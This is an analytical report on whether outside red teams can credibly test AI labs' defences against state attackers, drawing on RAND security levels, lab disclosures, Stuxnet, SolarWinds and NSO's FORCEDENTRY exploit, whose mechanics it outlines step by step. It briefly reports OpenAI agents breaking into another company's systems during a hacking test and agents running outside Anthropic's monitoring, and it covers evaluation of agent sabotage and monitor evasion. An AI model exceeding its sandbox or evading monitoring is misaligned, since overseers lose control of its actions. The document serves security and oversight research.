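# Who Can Credibly Test AI Labs' Security Against State Attackers

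## What would a credible test of an AI lab's security have to show?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, known as labs, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. The labs say they protect their models from theft, but how much protection they need depends on the thief. A criminal gang wants a quick return and will often move on to an easier target. A national intelligence service can work on one target for years, and besides hacking computers it can bribe employees, tap communications or tamper with equipment before delivery.

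When a lab claims it can withstand a state attacker, outsiders have to take much of that claim on trust. The obvious check is to authorize someone to attack the lab and see how far they get. The strength of that evidence depends on who the attacker was, what they could lawfully try, and whether anyone outside the lab gets an honest account of the result.

### What a state would want to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief avoids those costs and needs only the weights, the design of the network (which the weights may reveal) and some computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for roughly 750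 words. Thiergart, co-leader of a task force on defending labs against states, added in the talk *Security* (2025) that a thief can remove the safety training, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what.

"Lock Down the Labs," a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, made the most dramatic version of the case, arguing that an adversary could match trillions of dollars and decades of work by stealing one file. But the stolen model would provide that advantage only until a better one replaced it, and a state needs the research to build the better one.

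*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's July 2026 follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls this research "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. One of the paper's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that stole this method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Because that also takes chips, data and engineers, a stolen insight is worth most to a rival that already has them.

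Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a lab can keep them on a few servers with deliberately slow connections to the outside, but insights are in code, documents, laptops and researchers' heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious category of threat. A test confined to the servers would therefore miss much of what a state wants and the most likely way it would get it.

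A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks judged it "very likely" that Chinese intelligence services were targeting American labs. This is an assessment, not a documented case, though the incentive is clear. Theft may not be the only aim. Thiergart argued that if two countries were neck and neck, each would have a growing reason to sabotage the other's models or training data. Both RAND studies deal with theft, so a lab could satisfy every measure in them and still not know how well it would withstand sabotage.

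### Penetration tests, red teams and lab assessments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines penetration testing as a test in which assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", try to defeat a system's security features. In practice, the customer and the tester agree on which systems may be attacked, for how long, and by what methods.

A red team has a broader job. NIST defines a *red team* as a group authorised and organised to emulate a potential adversary's capabilities against an organisation's defences. It defines a *red team exercise* as one that reflects real-world conditions and assesses the organisation as well as its information systems. If a real adversary would phone the help desk pretending to be a locked-out employee, a red team should be able to do so too.

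AI companies also use "red teaming" to mean trying to coax a model into giving harmful answers. That tests the model, as does an experiment to see whether a model can hack a network. A lab security assessment tests the developer's own defences across its servers, offices, suppliers and staff. Good results on one kind of test are not evidence of how the other would turn out.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

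"As strong as a state" is too vague to test against. The field still uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study, which has five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes a single operation, not a whole country. The study also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing defences meant to stop an operation of the matching grade.

| Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | Matching defence |
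|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
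| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

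State-grade attackers are those at OC4 or OC5, and the difference between the two is large. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. It also described the defence against OC5 more cautiously, writing that SL4 "can likely thwart" OC4 attackers but only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart OC5 attackers.

Money is a poor measure of the gap between a lab's testers and state attackers. A large lab could spend $10 million on a test, but it could not buy the other things RAND lists from OC4 upwards, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The cost of one operation also understates a state's capabilities, because reusing tools it has already built adds little expense. Of the 38 ways of getting at model weights that RAND catalogued, eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and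 feasible for OC4 or OC5.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, who agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

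This disagreement affects what a test can show. A very good commercial team can check everything that needs checking if the optimists are right. But if the pessimists are right, a tester of true OC5 strength would always get in, and a lab could honestly be certified only against weaker attackers. Public evidence cannot easily settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts' views also seem to depend partly on their professional background. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts on protecting insights, some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the cost, while those from intelligence mostly thought such measures essential.

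The scale dates from 2024, and the 2026 report reprints its definitions, but work on the defences has progressed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, from labs, chip providers, data centre operators and the national security world, who are drawing up a technical roadmap to SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A standard specifies what a lab should build, but outsiders need other evidence to know whether the lab has built it and whether it works.

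Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most labs were finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Thiergart said this was a personal estimate, since there was no public statement of the labs' levels to check it against. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the labs at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop state attackers.

### What a failed attack proves

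If testers manage to copy a model's weights, they have shown that the lab had a weakness, whoever they are and however little they spent. A stronger attacker could presumably have done the same. Real intrusions can also prove a weakness. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Using a model is very different from copying its weights, but the breach showed, without a red team, that intruders could gain access through the contractor.

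A failed attack can mean either that the lab has no route a state could use or that the testers missed one. RAND's experts estimated that, against an ordinary technology company with only basic defences, an OC3 attacker would have less than a 20% chance of succeeding by placing a spy among the job candidates, and an OC5 attacker more than an 80% chance. A tester of OC3 strength who tried this would therefore probably fail even at such a company, so the failure would be very weak evidence that a lab could stop an OC5 attacker.

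Suppose that 80 of 100 labs have a route to the weights that a state could use (the 80 is invented for this example), and that a tester examines all 100 and finds a route 30% of the time when one exists. The tester catches 24 of the 80 and misses 56. The 20 labs without a route also pass, so 76 labs get a clean report, and 56 of them have a route. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a state could get into a given lab only from 80% to about 74%.

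A tester who finds such routes 90% of the time catches 72 and misses 8. Now 28 labs get a clean report and 8 of them have a route, which is 29%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a route before the test and *d* is the tester's detection rate, the chance after a clean test is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Both labs can truthfully announce that an outside red team failed to reach their weights, but only one of the announcements should change anyone's mind much. Even at that lab, the remaining 29% chance that a route to the weights exists is uncomfortably high. Lowering that chance from 80% to below 5% would take a tester who finds almost 99 of every 100 routes.

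A lab can make up for a weak tester by hiring several only if they tend to miss different routes. Seven independent testers who each have a 30% chance of finding a route in are together about as likely to find it as one tester with a 90% chance. But teams with similar tools and contracts will tend to miss the same routes, so a second clean report would add little to the first.

The model leaves out a good deal:

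- It treats a route as something a lab either has or lacks. A real lab may have several, some much easier to find than others, and the detection rate for anything outside the agreed scope is zero.
- It describes one moment. The lab may install new software or hire new people the week after the test.
- A usable route is not yet a theft. A state has to choose to use it, and the lab may notice in time.
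- Most awkwardly, nobody outside an intelligence service knows *d*. Measuring it would mean comparing what the testers find with what states can really do, and states keep that secret.

RAND's benchmarks offer a partial remedy by giving testers inside access, so they don't have to break in first. From SL3 upwards, the outside team gets the system's design and code, along with employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. At SL4, another team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out. RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system counts as having failed. A team that could never break through the outer layer can therefore still test the inner ones, but this approach helps less with attack routes that nobody on the team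 has thought of.

### Four conditions for a credible tester

The arithmetic also holds only if the tester is allowed to try whatever a state would try and outsiders get a true account of the outcome. Neither condition is guaranteed. A credible tester needs capability, authority, independence and the ability to report, all at the same time.

Capability is the skill, tools and experience to do what the attacker can do. RAND calls for an accredited outside firm at SL2, an elite and well-funded team at SL3, and at SL4 a team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, along with occasional integrity tests of employees. For SL5, RAND adds a dedicated group that looks for unknown software flaws, but it does not name anyone who could imitate an OC5 operation from end to end.

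Authority means permission from the law and from everyone whose property or people the test affects. A lab can consent to attacks on its own network, but it can't consent for its cloud provider or an employee's family, and no contract makes extortion lawful. If a tester with a 90% detection rate lacks permission to test half of the places where a route might run, that rate falls to 45%, and a clean report leaves a 69% chance that a route exists.

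Independence means that the tester gains nothing from a particular answer and the lab cannot influence the result. Suppose the same tester attacks everything, but commercial pressure turns half of the bad findings into clean reports. The chance that a route exists after a clean report is again 69%. A reader cannot tell this case from the previous one, or either of them from a good test.

The ability to report means that the result reaches the people who have to rely on it, with enough detail for them to judge it. Too much detail can weaken security, since a full public account of a test would guide the next attacker. RAND's SL4 benchmark has the lab treat details of how it protects its weights as sensitive. But a bare "passed" leaves out how strong the testers were and what they were forbidden to try, and those facts make the difference between 74% and 29%. Someone who learns only that a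 secret test took place, and not how it went, should stay at 80%.

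## Who do AI labs hire to test them now, and what is left out?

AI labs already bring in outsiders to check their security, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly. The two companies have said much less about who these outsiders were, what they tried and how far they got. Anthropic does specify which attackers it does not expect to stop, including state intelligence services.

### The attackers Anthropic sets aside

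In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its model Claude Opus 4. One part of ASL-3 limits what users can get the model to do, and the other, the Security Standard, protects the model's weights. In its report on these measures, Anthropic listed the attackers it meant to stop: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic insiders", and state-sponsored groups whose attacks were "undifferentiated", meaning not tailored to the target. It excluded nation-state attackers, sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. The listed attackers are roughly those RAND grades OC3 or below.

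Anthropic had widened its policy's exclusion of insiders that same month. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, in what Anthropic called a minor revision, it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The new wording also excludes, for example, an ordinary employee with no special skills whom a foreign service has blackmailed.

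Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The policy includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as an industry recommendation, for models that could replace the world's few leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. When it announced the rewrite, it also said that some safeguards it had envisaged, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve.

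That may well be right. But it means that Anthropic has made no promise of SL4 security for a tester to check.

Anthropic repeated the exclusions in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. According to an analysis of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, met that bar. Its statement about itself is stronger evidence than its statement about its rivals, whose defences it presumably has not tested. A red team that broke in using state methods would therefore not contradict Anthropic's claims, though it could show how large the gap is.

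### What Anthropic says about its tests

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting ASL-3. It would hire a range of outside red teams and penetration testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through its suppliers' software. It would also sweep its offices for listening devices and use red teams to test their physical security.

The 2025 report gave few details of the testing that followed. Anthropic said that it ran red team exercises, that "world-class penetration testers" probed its infrastructure and products, and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its controls. The report did not name the testers or say how long they worked, what access they had, or whether anyone got near the weights. It listed planting surveillance devices in offices and coercing employees as possible attacks, but did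 not say whether testers had simulated either.

The report also listed certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which auditors check whether a company has suitable security controls and follows them. These audits are useful because many break-ins exploit a control that somebody forgot to apply, but the auditors don't try to get past the controls.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule. Its automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find. The flaws were ways to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons, so the comparisons tested the model, not the company's defences against theft.

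Anthropic has also been trying out much stronger defences. It planned a small prototype of an extremely secure research environment, with isolated networks and physical security to match. In October, *Previous goals* reported that the company had mostly measured how much the isolation would slow work down, and "did not focus on" the physical controls. The February list of candidate projects had also included a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, but Anthropic chose two others. Anthropic may still vet its staff and guard its buildings, and it has since added data-centre security to its goals for July 2027. But a tester could learn little from the prototype about how the company would fare against a burglar or a recruited employee.

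Some weaknesses were discovered without any test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a contractor breach, probably the one described earlier. The company closed the route within a day, and nobody took any weights, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

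In another case that ai.rud.is drew from the Risk Report, AI agents were running outside Anthropic's monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company found out because one agent deleted a large number of jobs, whereas a spy would try not to delete anything.

### What OpenAI says about its tests

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes a security programme aligned with several ISO standards and supported by SOC 2 evaluations. In it, OpenAI says that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", but that summary does not identify the assessors or the attackers they considered.

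OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, with High and Critical as the main thresholds. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do at Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached Critical for hacking. It announced stronger encryption and protection for model weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Later that month, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

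OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer while staff "further hardened and red-teamed our research environments", according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company post. OpenAI did not say whether the red team came from inside or outside the company, or what it found.

The main reason for this work was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI needed to know whether a model could get past the barriers around it. Those barriers can also help prevent theft, because a network that keeps a model in can stop an intruder from sending the weights out. But testing them doesn't cover the ways a state might reach the servers, such as by bribing an administrator.

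OpenAI also uses outside red teams to test its models' safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes internal and external teams trying to get hacking help that Astra should refuse. The company also planned for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test what Astra could do (a later section covers the agencies' work). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not say in any of these 2026 posts which thieves it plans for and which it doesn't, so readers cannot tell from them whether it plans for states.

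Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee that penetration testing and red-teaming were among the foundations of AI security. Meserole did not describe a test of any particular lab or say which attackers each member plans for. The testimony shows that the industry's own body endorses such tests, but not how well Google or Meta would do in one. Meserole's list of members did not include xAI.

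### The firms that sell security work

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is one of the best-known private firms specialising in AI security, and its customers include AI labs. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study. This is good evidence that the firm understands how states attack. It also means that someone who sells security work to labs helped write the study's benchmarks, which include outside testing, though the benchmarks may still be sound.

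A firm can understand a state's methods without being able to use them. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes attackers up to "highly resourced nation-state operations" but does not claim that the firm's staff could imitate one. If a firm did make that claim, a buyer would want evidence from someone else, because the firm would be describing its own product.

Even an excellent firm has a conflict of interest when the lab it tests is paying. The lab normally chooses the tester, agrees the scope, receives the findings and decides whether to hire the firm again. This can distort the results without anyone lying, because the firm can propose a scope it knows the lab will find comfortable, or give the lab the benefit of the doubt on a borderline finding. The lab can then publicise only the tests that went well.

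How much this matters depends on why the lab wants the test. If the lab wants to find and fix its weaknesses, its interests and the tester's are fairly close, because a firm that misses things is wasting the lab's money. If it wants something to show regulators or investors, a clean report helps it more than an accurate one. The same firm could therefore do honest work helping a lab find its weaknesses and still be a poor source of public assurance.

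Bug bounties reverse the incentive, since hunters get paid only when they find something. Anthropic uses bounties for both its security and its filters. But the lab still decides what hunters may attack, and a lack of reports may only mean that the best hunters were busy elsewhere.

Anthropic's current policy provides for outside reviewers to comment publicly on its Risk Reports, and it limits their financial conflicts of interest. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not be teams whose revenue and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". A security firm that depended entirely on contracts from AI labs would not meet that standard, but the rules do not cover the penetration testers Anthropic hires.

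The policy also requires the wrong expertise for checking security. Reviewers must know how to evaluate dangerous abilities and tendencies in models, but they need not know how to break into a company. They would see nearly everything, since Anthropic may withhold material from them only for legal reasons. In the August report, Anthropic listed ten controls protecting its weights and, according to ai.rud.is, redacted the caveats on six without saying which six. A reviewer could read those caveats and judge whether they were serious, but someone would have to attack the other four controls to find out whether they have weaknesses that Anthropic doesn't know about.

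### What outside evaluators have seen

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to publishing an outside test of a lab's defences. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. Neither lab has disclosed this much about the work of its commercial testers.

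However, the exercise tested a different attacker. It examined whether an AI agent working inside Anthropic could do harm without being caught, and METR judged the results against Anthropic's claims about sabotage by its own models. The exercise was also small, with one person working for three weeks. An OC4 operation on RAND's scale takes 100 people working for a year, which is about 1,700 times as much labour. The METR tester had substantial inside access and help from Anthropic's staff, which makes up for some of the difference, but not for the lack of spies and intercepted communications.

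METR's other work for Anthropic was mostly reviewing documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It also saw non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. An outside organisation can evidently see a lab's confidential material and still disagree with the lab in public. But both reviews were about what models might do, and neither covered the risk of someone stealing them.

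The public mostly has to rely on the labs' own accounts of their defences against theft. The research organisation GovAI welcomed Anthropic's new reports and roadmap in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but said they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access than usual. It set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them.

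### What no published test covers

Labs have good reasons to keep some tests secret, so silence does not prove that nobody ran them. Still, Anthropic's ASL-3 report and roadmap and OpenAI's posts of August and September 2026 contain no account of a completed test in which outsiders did any of the following:

- **Recruiting staff.** Anthropic planned to simulate insider attacks, but lending a tester an employee's login does not show whether a real employee would accept money from a stranger, or report the offer.
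- **Tampering with equipment.** Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors. Neither company described anyone altering a device on its way to a lab or data centre to see whether staff would notice.
- **Entering buildings.** The 2024 plan for physical red-teaming at Anthropic has no published result.
- **Attacking through a partner.** Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including penetration tests of their own. Separate tests on each side can miss a route that crosses from one company to the other.
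- **Stealing research ideas.** The ASL-3 standard focuses on weights. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a project to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and protect them better, but did not choose it.

A state could also combine these methods, for example by using a recruited employee to learn which equipment to tamper with. Testing each defence separately would not show whether the lab could detect such a campaign while it was under way.

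## What can state hackers do that commercial red teams cannot?

Stuxnet and the SolarWinds hack are two of the best-documented state operations. In both, the attackers combined skilled hacking with actions that a client could not have authorised a commercial team to take.

### Stuxnet and SolarWinds

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, at least a year after its release. News reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

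The computers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz had no internet connection, but the Stuxnet worm could travel on USB sticks. It used four zero-days in Windows. Some of its files were signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as genuine. On most computers the worm did no damage. When it reached Siemens controllers arranged like those at Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw recordings of normal readings.

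The people who built the Stuxnet worm evidently knew Iran's Natanz plant well. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges like Iran's. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had supplied information about Natanz and helped get the worm inside. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the targets that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

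A lab that kept its weights on isolated servers could face the same sort of attack. To imitate it fully, testers would need several unknown flaws, a copy of the lab's equipment to practise on, another company's signing keys and perhaps a helper on the staff. They could buy the equipment and possibly the flaws, but stealing the keys would be a crime against a company that had not agreed to the test. The lab could instead set its servers to trust a test key, which would show how much damage a stolen key could do but not how hard it is to steal one.

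SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the company's network by September 2019. They first made a harmless change to Orion's code to see whether it would reach customers in an update. They added a back door only after this test, and SolarWinds unknowingly signed it and sent it out from March 2020.

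Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the Orion update that contained the back door. The back door waited up to two weeks before contacting the hackers' servers, and its traffic looked like Orion's own. The hackers ignored most of these customers and broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. FireEye, a security company whose business was catching such hackers, had also installed the update. The hackers went undiscovered until December 2020, when FireEye investigated a theft of the tools that its own red teams used.

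To repeat this against a lab, a red team would have to break into one of the lab's suppliers and send a malicious update to all of that supplier's customers, which the lab has no right to permit. The lab could let the testers install a malicious update on its own machines to see whether its staff noticed, but that would not test the supplier's defences.

### Money, skill and law

The obstacle for a private firm differs from one resource to the next, and so does the best substitute a lab can arrange.

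| What a state has | Main limit on a private firm | What a lab can arrange instead |
|---|---|---|
| A stock of zero-days | Money and skill | Give testers the access that a zero-day would have won them |
| Years of patience | Money | Pay for a longer test, or start the testers further inside |
| Interception of communications | Law | Let testers read traffic on the lab's own network |
| Human agents | Law | Ask a few employees to play the part of a spy |
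| Physical entry | Law, outside the lab's own premises | Get written permission from every owner and landlord |
| Pressure on suppliers | Law | Ask a supplier to cooperate |
| Freedom from prosecution | Law | Authorise attacks on agreed targets only |

RAND separates attackers who can find and use individual zero-days from those with "direct access to zero-days at scale". A good commercial team can find and use individual zero-days, but a state with a stock of them can try another the day after a target fixes one. A firm has to recover the cost of each zero-day from its clients, and if one client's defenders notice it, the software's maker will fix it and the firm will lose its investment. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible access at scale is, so the size of the gap between states and commercial teams is uncertain.

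Governments can also legally require companies to tell them about flaws, which a commercial red team cannot do whatever its budget. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists.

According to RAND, most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, whereas a client usually pays testers for weeks or months. A large lab could afford a longer test, since ten testers at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million over two years. It is harder to imitate a spy's freedom to keep a vulnerability secret and use it again the next year, because a tester who finds one ought to tell the client promptly.

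The law is the main limit on commercial red teams' use of the other resources. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and take information from it, but exempts authorised intelligence work by American agencies. Foreign spies are not exempt, but they seldom face trial if they stay in their own country. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial. The staff of a security firm in London or San Francisco can't count on avoiding prosecution.

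Labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so they can't authorise a red team to attack every system they depend on. Microsoft, for example, lets customers of its Azure cloud attack their own systems there without asking first, but forbids them to go after other customers' data or phish Microsoft's employees. State hackers could try both. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, says that ordinary assessments rarely test routes from one organisation into another because of network ownership, legal agreements and the opacity of vendors.

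The same limit applies to interception. A lab can tell its staff that it monitors the office network and let testers listen there, but it cannot let them tap a phone company, as a state might. In 2024 American agencies said that hackers linked to China had got into several telecommunications companies, taken customers' call records and reached the private communications of a small number of people.

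State hackers can use government power to pressure suppliers, while a commercial red team can only ask for their help. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese supplier may have little choice. Private firms also lack the power to intercept a delivery and tamper with the equipment, which a later section covers. A lab's own government can often put more pressure on its suppliers than a foreign one can, and RAND warns that its analysis understates the difficulty for labs in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically.

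Commercial red teams regularly break into clients' offices, and some are good at it. The tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. But a client's permission doesn't always protect testers from arrest. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building. Prosecutors took more than four months to drop the charges. A lab that rents space in someone else's data centre could put its testers in the same position.

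Commercial red teams can also lie to employees on the phone, if the lab agrees. But a state trying to recruit an employee may use bribery, blackmail or threats to relatives. A later section discusses whether anyone can test for that ethically.

### How much of the skill is already private

In hacking itself, some private companies have come very close to states. The clearest case is NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, captured FORCEDENTRY, an NSO exploit used against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021), of Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team, called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen and judged that NSO's capabilities rivalled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states".

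FORCEDENTRY needed only the target's phone number or Apple username, and the victim did not have to tap on anything. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sent a file with a name ending in ".gif". The iPhone ignored the name, worked out that the file was really a PDF, and opened it before showing the message.
2. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for compressing scanned pages. To decide how much memory to set aside, the phone added up the number of symbols in the image. The attackers chose numbers so large that the counter overflowed and started again from near zero.
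3. The phone therefore reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. This damaged the record of the image's size, so that further drawing commands could read and change memory outside the image.
4. At this point an attacker would normally run a script to find a way around the memory, but JBIG2 has no scripting. It does have commands for combining pieces of an image with logical operations such as AND and XOR, and anyone with enough of these can build a computer. NSO's engineers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small one, with its own adder and memory registers, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

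So a private company can employ people able to do this. But NSO sold a way into phones, and its government customers chose the targets. It had no spies inside the activist's circle and no power over Apple. When WhatsApp sued, NSO claimed immunity because it worked for governments, but American courts rejected the claim. In December 2024 a judge found NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for sending spyware through WhatsApp's servers. A red team that attacked a lab's staff through a messaging service would have to consider the same law, even if all those employees had agreed.

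Firms can also buy exploits they cannot develop themselves. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop an exploit that runs code through the Chrome browser. In April 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered between $5 million and $7 million for a set of flaws that would break into an iPhone. One purchase at that price would use at least half of the $10 million that RAND allows for a whole OC4 operation. A rich lab could still afford it, but brokers mostly resell to governments and their contractors, and may not want a customer who will report the flaw to Apple after the test. A firm that stockpiled exploits would also become a target, as the theft of exploits from the contractor Trenchant showed. AI agents that find flaws may have changed these prices since, and the next section covers how much they help private testers.

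People with experience of state operations are also moving into the labs. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on how technology companies are responding to state espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

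These people presumably know much of what a lab should worry about, and they could help a red team choose realistic methods. But the jobs whose purpose is stated are defensive, and nothing in the report suggests that either company is building an attack team with them. They also had to leave behind their former employers' tools and legal powers.

Three former American intelligence and military staff lost their legal protection but evidently kept their skills when they went to work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. According to the US Justice Department, they supported and supervised the creation of hacking systems that, like FORCEDENTRY, needed no action by the victim. In 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges.

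### Government red teams fall short too

A government team might avoid the legal limits on commercial red teams, but the people who test a government's defences are not usually the people who attack its enemies, and they have much smaller resources. RAND cites a 2020 Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, but not all of it goes to attackers. GAO, the US government's audit office, describes military cyber organisations that do a mixture of attacking, defending and running networks.

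The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether military systems would work in combat, including under cyberattack, and has complained about red teams for years. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted the office saying that the teams were "stretched thin by high demand" and could not routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by near-equal powers. In its assessments for the 2022 financial year, DOT&E again said that shortages of money and staff limited tests against teams imitating nation states.

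The latest findings are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March. Its cyber programme supported more than 70 events that year and found that red teams were having more trouble getting into military networks and staying there. The defences may have improved, since the armed services had been installing new tools to detect intruders, but the red teams may also have fallen behind. DOT&E said the teams needed more resources to expand their capabilities and do more work.

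*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the DOT&E report, lists areas where cyber test teams need more expertise, including cloud systems, systems that exchange data by radio, and AI-based attack and defence. The cloud and AI expertise would matter a great deal in a test of an AI lab.

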